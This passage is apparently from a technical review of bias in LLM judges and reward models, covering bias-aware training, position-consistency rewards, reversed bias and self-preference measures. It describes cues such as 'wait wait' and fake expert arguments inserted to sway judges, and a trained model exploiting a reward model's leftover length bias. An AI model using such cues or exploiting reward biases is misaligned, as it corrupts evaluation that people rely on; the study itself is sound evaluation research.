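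| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Cold start only | 72.8% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Both stages, ordinary data | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Supervised, with OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 77.4% | 51.4% |
| GRPO only, bias-aware data | 71.7% | 76.5% | 12.7% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Both stages, bias-aware data | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |

Ordinary training lowered BSR from 26.9% to 20.7%, even without a debiasing signal. Adding the bias-aware data roughly halved that, to 10.8%.

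Nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The cold start alone left BSR at 26.4%, but it used few examples and mainly taught the judge the format, so supervised fine-tuning on more data could still help.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, suggest that supervised fine-tuning may fall short because models learn to sound independent without checking the answer. They trained small models to answer multiple-choice questions despite misleading cues, such as a claim that 90% of people choose a certain option. After supervised fine-tuning, 89% of 50 sampled reasoning traces contained remarks about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge. After reinforcement learning, 72% contained such remarks and 87% used relevant knowledge.

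The discriminative results separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective. The hinge loss in the table is an older objective that requires only that the better answer outscore the worse one by a fixed margin.

| Base model | Objective | Data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
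| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge | With OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge | Bias-aware | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive | Ordinary | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hinge | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive | Bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

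Training Qwen2.5-7B on the bias-aware data lowered its BSR by 18 or 19 points with either objective, while changing the objective lowered it by only 2 or 3. An evaluator who already has a pipeline for training reward models could therefore get most of the benefit by changing only the data.

The comparison with OffsetBias is somewhat unfair because the bias-aware data cover the same biases as JudgeBiasBench, while Park and colleagues built OffsetBias around errors and without this test in mind. The later section on new biases discusses this problem further.

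### What the training costs

The bias-aware generative judge did slightly worse than the judge trained on ordinary data on all four general benchmarks. On JudgeBench, it agreed with the correct labels on 49.7% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for the other judge, a difference of 13 pairs out of 350. It also scored 0.7 points lower on RewardBench, 0.9 lower on RMB (a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness) and 2.5 lower on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors despite differences in style.

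More bias-aware data made the losses larger without reducing the bias further.

| Bias-aware to ordinary pairs | BSR | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 20.7% | 80.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| 1 to 4 | 10.8% | 79.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 11.1% | 72.3% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 4 to 4 | 11.9% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

One bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones was enough. The proportions don't easily explain the jump to 15.1% and back, so it probably came from chance differences between training runs. If so, chance may also explain other small differences in this study. For instance, removing the format penalty raised BSR from 10.8% to 13.6%, a smaller change than the jump in the table.

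Zhou and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger generative judges had a clearly lower BSR. Size made little difference to the BSR of discriminative judges, although the larger ones were more accurate.

### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

The simplest way to train a judge against position bias is to include every pair twice, once in each order. This alone does little for consistency. When Park and colleagues did it, accuracy on LLMBar rose from 76.4% to 81.4%, but position consistency on MT-Bench only rose from 88.3% to 88.4%. The training treats the two copies as unrelated examples, so nothing links the verdict in one order to the verdict in the other.

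In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed the judge both orders of each answer pair in the same training batch and gave it a reward of 1 only if it picked the better answer both times. A judge that always chooses the first answer earns no reward, and neither does one that is consistently wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 synthetic pairs and tested it on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a larger set of answers to questions with checkable solutions.

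| Training | Verdict changed, PPE | Right in both orders, PPE | Verdict changed, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| One random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |

The reward reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, by 8.1 points on PPE but only 1.7 on JudgeBench. After training, more than a quarter of the verdicts still depended on that order.

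Scoring each answer separately worked better. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version of the judge to score one answer at a time from 0 to 10, rewarding it when it scored the better answer of a pair higher. This judge can't have a position bias, but it can give both answers the same score, which it did on 9.4% of PPE pairs and 8.0% of JudgeBench pairs. It ranked the answers correctly on 53.8% of PPE pairs and 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs. For a small judge, changing the format may reduce position bias better than training for consistency. The advantage shrank as the judge got larger, and at 70 billion parameters the two formats were equally accurate on JudgeBench.

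Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed the advantage instead of the reward. The judge writes 32 judgments of each pair, 16 in each order. Let $R$ be the reward for one judgment. The method compares it with all 32 judgments and also with the 16 in the same order:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{order}}}{\sigma_{\text{order}}}$$

Suppose the judge is correct 12 times out of 16 when the better answer comes first, but only 4 out of 16 when it comes second. A correct verdict has an advantage of 1.58 when the better answer is first and 2.73 when it is second, so training most strongly reinforces the correct verdicts that went against the position bias. A wrong verdict has an advantage of −2.73 when the better answer is first and −1.58 when it is second.

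The fine-tuning started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and used about 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension problems. The table shows the results on JudgeBench.

| Training | Position consistency | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.9% | 42.9% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 73.4% | 52.0% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7% | 51.7% |
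| GRPO, both orders linked | 81.1% | 56.9% |

Linking the orders gave the best result and took half as long to train as treating them as separate examples. Both parts of the formula were necessary. With only the comparison across all 32 judgments, consistency was 69.4%, hardly better than without training. Training also reduced accuracy on other kinds of judging. On HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, although a version trained from a weaker starting model improved on that test.

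*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler adjustment for judges of creative writing. If the judge prefers the first answer in 60 of 100 comparisons in a batch, its correct verdicts for first answers are weighted by 0.8 in training, and those for second answers by 1.2.

### Rewarding agreement with earlier verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, also reward consistency, but of another kind. Their judge trains without human labels, and its reward depends on agreement with its own current and past verdicts, not on agreement between the two orders. Count a verdict for answer A as +1 and a verdict for B as −1. The training label for a pair is:

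$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(\text{mean of current verdicts} + \text{mean of earlier labels})$$

If three of the judge's eight current verdicts on a pair favour A (+1 each) and five favour B (−1 each), their mean is −0.25. If the earlier labels have a mean of +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the label is A. Each verdict for A then earns a reward of +1, and each verdict for B earns −1. A correct explanation that resembles the judge's other explanations of the same pair can earn a further 0.1.

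The share of JudgeBench pairs that Qwen3-4B got right in both orders rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% after reinforcement learning on labelled data. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 54.3% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% with reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues also report less position bias.

This method is better at correcting unstable verdicts than systematic bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would produce labels that favour long answers, and training would then reward it for agreeing with them. Correcting systematic bias still requires human labels or pairs for which the evaluator already knows the better answer.

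### Whether the judge learns the opposite bias

When every pair appears in both orders, an answer's position is unrelated to its quality. The bias-aware data are not balanced this way for features such as length and formatting, because GPT-4o adds them only to wrong answers. A judge could therefore do well by penalizing headings or citations, without getting better at recognizing quality.

Park and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2024, writing that a collection of counterexamples naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction. They advised against using OffsetBias without ordinary data. Their data could also bias a judge against GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 worse answers.

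The results from Zhou and colleagues give some reason for concern, because the trained generative judge was right on 77.4% of the biased pairs but only 72.1% of the originals. An unbiased judge should be about equally accurate on both. The two trained reward models were also more accurate on the biased pairs.

The published rates imply that adding the features corrected about 590 of the generative judge's wrong verdicts and made about 350 of its right ones wrong. McNemar's statistic for these counts is about 61, so the improvement is clearly significant. Before training, adding the features made the judge less accurate, correcting 416 verdicts and turning 886 wrong.

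The rewritten pairs may have clearer winners, which could be a harmless explanation for part of the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm the better answer in most of these pairs before they entered the benchmark, but the original versions didn't have to pass this check.

Zhou and colleagues take the high accuracy on biased pairs as a sign of robustness. They warn that too much bias-aware data can make a judge overfit to the features, but they don't test for reversed bias. JudgeBiasBench can't detect reversed bias for features such as length and formatting, because those features appear only on the worse answer. The new tests of citations, confident wording and formatting in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* have the same limitation, as the paper's description of its test pairs shows.

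Statements of identity are a partial exception. They appear on wrong answers in training but on the better answer in the benchmark, so a judge that learned to penalize them would lose correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate results for each bias after training. The Llama-3.1-8B reward model's overall BSR of 9.3% rules out a complete reversal, but identity statements make up about a fifth of its test pairs and could still have overturned up to 45% of its correct verdicts on those pairs.

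The general benchmarks are indirect evidence against a severe reversal. If the judge had started rejecting every long or well-formatted answer, its agreement on RewardBench would probably have fallen by more than 0.7 points. The larger losses with more bias-aware data could reflect mild reversal or a smaller share of ordinary training data. The length correction that Xu and colleagues tested could also do harm when length was correlated with quality, though less easily if the judge was strongly biased.

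### Tests of reversed bias

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested for reversal directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions that included a claim about what most people choose, then measured how often its answer stayed the same when such a claim appeared.

| Training | Unchanged when the claim is wrong | Unchanged when the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Claim always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
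| Claim right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

Training only on wrong claims reversed the bias. The model resisted wrong claims better but also abandoned more of its answers when the claim was right. A test with only wrong claims would have made this training look like the best of the three.

When the claim was right half the time, the model gained almost as much resistance to wrong claims and lost almost no accuracy on right ones. Some of the original bias remained, but the gap between its accuracy with a right claim and with a wrong one shrank from 13.7 points before training (83.8% and 70.1%) to 8.6 points after (91.9% and 83.3%).

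The balanced data were not enough on their own. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model behaved much as it had before training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore added another reward:

| Claim | Model's answer | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +γ₁ |
| Wrong | Follows the claim | −γ₁ |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −γ₂ |

The ratio of the two penalties determines whether following or opposing the claim earns more when the model can only guess the answer. On a question with two options, always following the claim then earns (1 − γ₁)/2 on average, including the reward of 1 for a correct answer, and always opposing it earns (1 + γ₁ − γ₂)/2. These are equal only when γ₂ is twice γ₁. If γ₂ is smaller than that, opposing the claim earns more on these questions, which would encourage reversed bias.

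These experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the results may differ for judging open-ended answers. The same principle should apply to a judge's training data, so the better answer should have the headings or citations in half of the altered pairs. A test for reversed bias needs the same balance, as in Lukassen and colleagues' audit.

Comparing the judge's preferences with people's can also reveal overcorrection. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models fine-tuned on pairs that target length, jargon and vagueness together, and measures how strongly the models favour each feature.

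| Feature | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

Neither preference fell below the human level, so this training reduced the judge's biases without reversing them. It also lowered the judge's RewardBench score by about 0.9%. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in some reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias.

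A reversed bias would be especially harmful in the recent judges that already penalize padding and invented citations. Training them on more pairs in which the worse answer has those features would strengthen that bias, so the evaluator should check the direction of a bias before building data to correct it.

Bias that remains after fine-tuning can affect another model if the judge's scores serve as its training reward. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers reduced the length bias of a scoring model and then used its scores to train another model. The trained model exploited the remaining dependence on length, and its answers became longer or shorter depending on the strength of the correction. Correcting one feature can also strengthen another. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two length corrections to one reward model made the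 trained model's answers 22% and 6% shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 and 0.62, respectively. A second reward model showed no such increase.

### Using human-reviewed cases as training data

Human-reviewed cases are easy to use in this kind of training because GRPO needs only a pair and the correct verdict, so reviewers don't have to write explanations for the judge to imitate. Selecting preference data carefully also seems to help. Two Skywork reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B had BSRs of 20.6% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of the newer series to more data and better filtering, though the two models may differ in other ways.

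Escalated cases alone make a poor debiasing set because they leave out most of the judge's confident mistakes. Pairs flagged for a known bias or found in random audits are more likely to contain the errors that training should correct.

The training data should include the cases in which reviewers agreed with the judge. Suppose reviewers examine 100 pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer, and they overturn 40 of its verdicts. The shorter answer is better in all 40 corrections, so training on them alone would teach the judge to prefer short answers. Including the 60 confirmed verdicts prevents this, as would adding some pairs on which the judge chose the shorter answer. Cases with no clear winner should be labelled as ties or left out.

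Human review probably can't supply all the training data. *J4R* used about 10,000 pairs and *J1* used 22,000. At the pace Feng and colleagues measured for close comparisons, even 1,000 pairs would take one reviewer about 173 hours.

However, one human label can support several training examples. The evaluator can take a reviewed pair and make one version with headings added to the worse answer and another with headings added to the better one. Showing the original and both versions in each order gives six examples, in which neither headings nor position indicates the right answer. People should check a sample of the rewrites, as in a bias audit. This method extends the balanced design of Wang, Zhao and colleagues to open-ended answers, where they have not tested it.

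### Keeping the calibration set out of training

An evaluator can't set the threshold for human review using pairs the judge was trained on, because the judge will do better on those than on new ones. Suppose it is wrong on 2% of training pairs and 12% of new pairs. If half of the calibration set comes from the training data and the threshold accepts 100 pairs from each half, the judge will make about 14 errors on the 200 accepted pairs. With α and δ at 10%, that is just few enough to pass the binomial test. The evaluator would conclude that the error rate is probably below 10%, when it would be 12% on new pairs.

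The evaluator should assign each question, along with all its answers and rewrites, to either training or calibration before anyone reviews it. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because the same pair in the opposite order, a rewritten version, or another answer to the same question can also reveal the right verdict.

This division also suits how the cases arise. Escalated and flagged cases can go into training, while a random sample is reserved for setting the threshold.

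An evaluator who tries several mixes of training data should compare the resulting judges on a separate development set, not on the calibration set or the final bias test. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by accuracy on RewardBench and then reported results on the same benchmark, so those scores may be slightly too high.

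## Training on varied reasoning styles and reducing preference for familiar ones

Judges can learn to ignore headings and invented citations, but signs of careful reasoning are harder to teach them to ignore because good answers often have them too. A phrase such as "let me think" is easy to add and doesn't make a conclusion valid. Judges may also favour answers in their own style. One proposed remedy is to train them on sound and unsound reasoning in many styles, so that style no longer predicts the right verdict.

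### Fake signs of reasoning

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called THEATER in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* to test whether the appearance of reasoning sways judges. They tested ten reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before answering, and seven ordinary models. Each judge chose between two answers on 100 items from each of eight datasets. Four datasets contained preferences between answers, and four contained factual questions with one right and one wrong option. The researchers then added one of six cues.

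| Cue | Place in the prompt | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Between the answers | "wait wait" |
| Thinking | Between the answers | "Let me think." |
| Second thoughts | Between the answers | "However, on the second thought." |
| Shallow argument | After both answers | A claim that most experts favour the wrong answer |
| Deep argument | After both answers | Several plausible steps towards the wrong answer |
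| Fake reflection | After both answers | A change of mind in favour of the wrong answer |

With the three short cues, the wrong answer always came second, so each cue made it look like a correction of the first answer. The table shows the average effect of these three cues.

| Judges | Datasets | Accuracy lost | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Preferences | 7.3 points | 80% |
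| Reasoning models | Preferences | 5.1 points | 75% |
| Ordinary models | Facts | 3.5 points | 88% |
| Reasoning models | Facts | 2.6 points | 84% |

*Losses calculated from the published accuracies. The paper's own averages are somewhat larger.*

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models resist these cues better than reasoning models because they changed fewer verdicts, but the ordinary models also lost more accuracy. On the preference dataset Truthy-DPO, the reasoning models changed 45% of their verdicts, while their accuracy fell only from 63% to 57%. About 25% of all verdicts must have gone from right to wrong and about 20% from wrong to right. The judges ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run, and the study didn't measure how many verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, so the reasoning models may have changed more verdicts simply because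 their output was less stable.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar "wait, wait, wait" cue and found no clear disadvantage for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini lost 8.5%, compared with 8.7% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't write a reasoning trace first. The small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 33.7%.

The longer arguments lowered accuracy more on factual questions. In the chemistry set, ordinary models were right 78% of the time without a cue but only 39% to 43% with an argument for the wrong answer. Reasoning models fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 5% to 14% of the questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the argument. The shallow argument only appeals to what experts think and gives no reasoning, so its effect is closer to authority or bandwagon bias.

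The reasoning traces suggest how this happens. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the inserted claim that many experts preferred an answer, then chose that answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues also argue that the short cues make judges overconfident, but they cite only a few traces as evidence. In two of the three examples they print for short cues, the judge still reached the right answer. Prompts that warned judges about such cues gave mixed results.

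### A preference for reasoning models' stories

A judge may also favour the output of reasoning models even when it can't see their reasoning. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares short stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary models from the same companies. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. For each pair they chose a winner on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then an overall winner.

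The LLM judge was an ensemble of Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B in various set-ups. It scored each story separately on the same five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average won.

| Pairing | Pairs | Human votes for the reasoning model | Judge's verdicts for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 20 | 60.0% | 100% |
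| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 20 | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 60 | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. On the five separate qualities, the reasoning models received 58.0% of the human votes.

The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% overstates the bias, because it compares the judge's verdicts with individual readers' votes. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would choose GPT-5 every time. The GPT results alone are therefore compatible with a fair judge. The DeepSeek results are harder to explain this way, because readers leaned towards the ordinary model but the judge almost always chose the other model. On those 20 pairs, the judge's overall preference matched the readers' only 30% of the time.

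Two readers agreed on 53.9% of judgments on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and none of the readers' three overall preferences differed significantly from an even split. The study shows that the judge had a consistent preference where readers didn't, but it can't show which story in a pair was better.

Converting scores into wins made the judge's preference look stronger than it was. DeepSeek-R1's stories scored only 0.21 points higher on average than DeepSeek-V3's, yet they won 19 of 20 comparisons. Evaluators could show this by reporting the score difference alongside the win rate.

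The cause of the preference is unclear. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation. The reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judge models, than the other stories were, and both Llama models came out before reasoning models were common.

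The judge had passed an earlier check, in which its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings on an older set of 97 stories. That set included stories by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were larger and easier to judge. The judge's agreement with humans on that set didn't carry over to stories that were closer in quality.

### Separating self-preference from quality

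To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the majority verdict of three outside judges as a reference. Let δ be the true quality lead of the judge's own answer and *b* its extra preference for that answer. Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the judge's win rate for itself and the rate an unbiased judge would give it:

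$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Outside judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and a comparison with that figure alone would make Qwen look biased toward its own answers.

The same bias produces a smaller DBG score when one answer is clearly better. With *b* at 0.5, the score is 12 points for two equally good answers but only 4 points when δ is 2, so scores from different pairs of models aren't directly comparable.

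Poor judgment can also raise the DBG score, even without self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scored 41.7 points when its answers competed with Llama-3.1-70B's. A judge that guesses picks its own answers half the time. If the outside judges pick those answers only 8% of the time, guessing alone produces a score of 42 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but part of the difference may be that larger models judge better.

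Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid this problem by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that didn't, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is:

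$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

$\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is how often it picks a given answer by another model in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer on 74.1% of pairs and a given answer by another model on 43.4%, so its β is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score, −0.229, because it usually rejected its own answers. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. More capable models were not consistently less biased.

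Subtracting $\rho_{\text{other}}$ corrects for position bias, since a judge that follows position rarely picks the same answer in both orders. Yang, Hu and colleagues also expect it to cancel general style preferences, but it can't fully do so. When neither answer is the judge's own, either one can serve as the given answer, so $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is about half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge favours. If LongCat favours a layout that is more common in its own answers than in others, its β still rises. Checking whether other judges also favour LongCat's answers in the same pairs would help separate self-preference from a widely shared preference.

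A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B had a β of −0.001, but it chose almost entirely by position, picking the same answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time.

Both methods depend on outside judges, which can share biases with the judge under test. Chen and colleagues' reference agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked three experts to group answers of equal quality, and the automatic method matched the experts' groupings on 79.8% of pairs deliberately chosen to be close in quality. The best protection against a misleading reference is to have people label a sample of these close pairs.

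### The part played by style and training data

Chen and colleagues tested whether self-preference depends on style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the outside judges for this test. The table gives the DBG scores in percentage points.

| Judge | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
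| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The scores fell by 30% to 61% but not to zero, so style seems to explain part of the preference. The scores could also have fallen because DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them. That would bring the two models closer in quality, which lowers the score of a judge that is partly guessing. The researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts to check that the meaning was unchanged, but this test is too coarse to rule out small improvements.

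An evaluator could use the same method when running the judge, by rewriting all answers in one style first. This adds a model call for each answer, and the rewriting model may remove errors that the judge should catch.

Training data matter too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, and their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own versions, trained on different data, scored higher, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for them (10.5 and 2.1 points, or 6.1 and 7.6 points). Shared training may also have made the two models' answers more alike, leaving a judge fewer differences on which to base a preference, so the lower scores don't show that either model would be fairer to a third model's answers.

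Learning to reason doesn't remove self-preference. In comparisons between Llama-3.1-70B and three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary Qwen model had a DBG score, a measure of self-preference, of 2.6 points, and the two reasoning versions scored 4.8 and 0.6. QwQ-32B had the lowest score, but outside judges already preferred its answers in 92.4% of comparisons, which left little room for a higher one.

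### Attempts to reduce self-preference

The simplest precaution is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers. This rules out self-preference in the strict sense, but judges can still share a preference for another model's style. In the story study, the judges had written none of the stories and still favoured one side almost every time.

When that isn't possible, the evaluator can change how the judge reaches its verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression but is less likely to decide which answer is more accurate. This approach reduced β by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models. A reduction of that size would leave LongCat with a β of about 0.21, still one of the highest of the 20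 models. According to the paper, the original method scored each answer separately, so some of the improvement may come from the switch to direct comparison.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed the model's internal state instead. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the numbers a model computes at one of its layers, without changing its weights. In the simpler of their two methods, the vector is the difference between the average internal state in unbiased and in biased judgments:

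$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unbiased}} - \bar{h}_{\text{biased}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's state as it judges a new pair, and α sets the strength of the change. The other method optimizes a vector to raise the probability of the unbiased choice and lower that of the biased one.

Llama-3.1-8B judged its own summaries of news articles against those of GPT-3.5. Three outside judges also decided which summary was better. When Llama preferred its own summary, the preference counted as justified if they agreed and unjustified if they didn't. The table shows how many of Llama's original verdicts each method reversed. The vectors came from prompts that either hid or showed who had written each summary.

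| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Correct choice of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

A good method would reverse every verdict in the first column and none in the other two. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified verdicts, about twice as many as fine-tuning. But the two average-difference vectors also reversed most of the justified ones. They mainly pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, regardless of which summary was better.

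With 100 pairs of each kind, the unchanged judge would be right on 200 of the 300, because it is wrong on all of the first kind. Fine-tuning would raise this to 230. The best vector would leave it at 200, because it makes as many verdicts wrong as it corrects, and the other three vectors would lower it. Fine-tuning was the better method by this measure, but its results may be inflated because the researchers apparently trained on all their labelled examples.

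Barzdukas and colleagues also report that warning the judge about its bias in the prompt reversed none of the unjustified verdicts. Their figures for the other two groups, 88% and 100%, are hard to interpret. If these are reversal rates, the warning reversed every justified self-preference and no unjustified one. They may instead be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, in which case the warning had almost no effect.

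The labels are a more serious problem. People who checked the outside judges' decisions agreed with 84.7% of those that labeled self-preference justified, but only 43.8% of those that labeled it unjustified. More than half of the supposed bias may therefore have been reasonable, and reversing 97% of it would have introduced new mistakes. The experiment also covers only one small judge and one task, and steering needs access to a model's internal state, which most commercial providers don't offer.

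### Whether varied reasoning styles would help

Training on varied styles is meant to stop a judge from using style as a shortcut, but this works only if sound and unsound reasoning are balanced within each style. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 terse solutions, of which 900 are right, and 1,000 solutions full of self-corrections, of which 300 are right. A judge could do well on these data by preferring terse solutions. If half of the solutions in each style were right, style would not help predict the verdict. This extends the balanced design from the previous section.

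For pairwise judges, the evaluator also has to balance how styles are paired. With four styles, there are 16 ways to pair the style of a sound solution with that of an unsound one, and each should appear equally often. Otherwise the judge might learn that a formal proof usually beats an informal explanation.

A second version of the proposal varies the reasoning traces that the judge learns to write. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who changed the teacher model that wrote the traces for the first stage of their bias-aware training. Reinforcement learning followed in every case. One version had no teacher and learned from verdicts alone.

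| Teacher | BSR | Accuracy, original pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 45.4% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.1% | 75.1% | 80.7% | 40.6% | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 72.9% | 78.5% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.8% | 72.1% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

GPT-4o's traces gave the lowest BSR, but no teacher was best on every benchmark. Gemini's traces barely reduced bias. Skipping the first stage gave a BSR of 12.7%, lower than with Gemini's traces or with verdicts alone.

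These differences may not be due to the teachers, because they are smaller than the unexplained jump in BSR between training runs described in the previous section. GPT-4o had also written and checked the wrong answers in the training pairs, so its traces may have suited them especially well.

More importantly, each judge learned from only one teacher, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the teacher, not of training on several reasoning styles. The proposal is plausible, but apparently no published experiment has trained one judge on a single style and an otherwise identical judge on several, then compared their bias.

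There is particular reason to doubt the second version. Supervised fine-tuning in the multiple-choice experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues taught models to sound independent without using relevant knowledge. A judge that imitates three teachers could likewise learn to sound careful in three styles without being careful. Varying the style of the answers the judge evaluates seems more promising, because reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for finding the flaw regardless of style.

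A direct test would be fairly simple. Zhou and colleagues used about 1,200 traces in the first stage, so a researcher could compare training on 1,200 traces from one teacher with training on 400 from each of three. To test the other version, the researcher could rewrite the same sound and flawed solutions in several styles and set one style aside for testing. One judge would train on a single remaining style and another on all the remaining styles, with the same number of examples for each.

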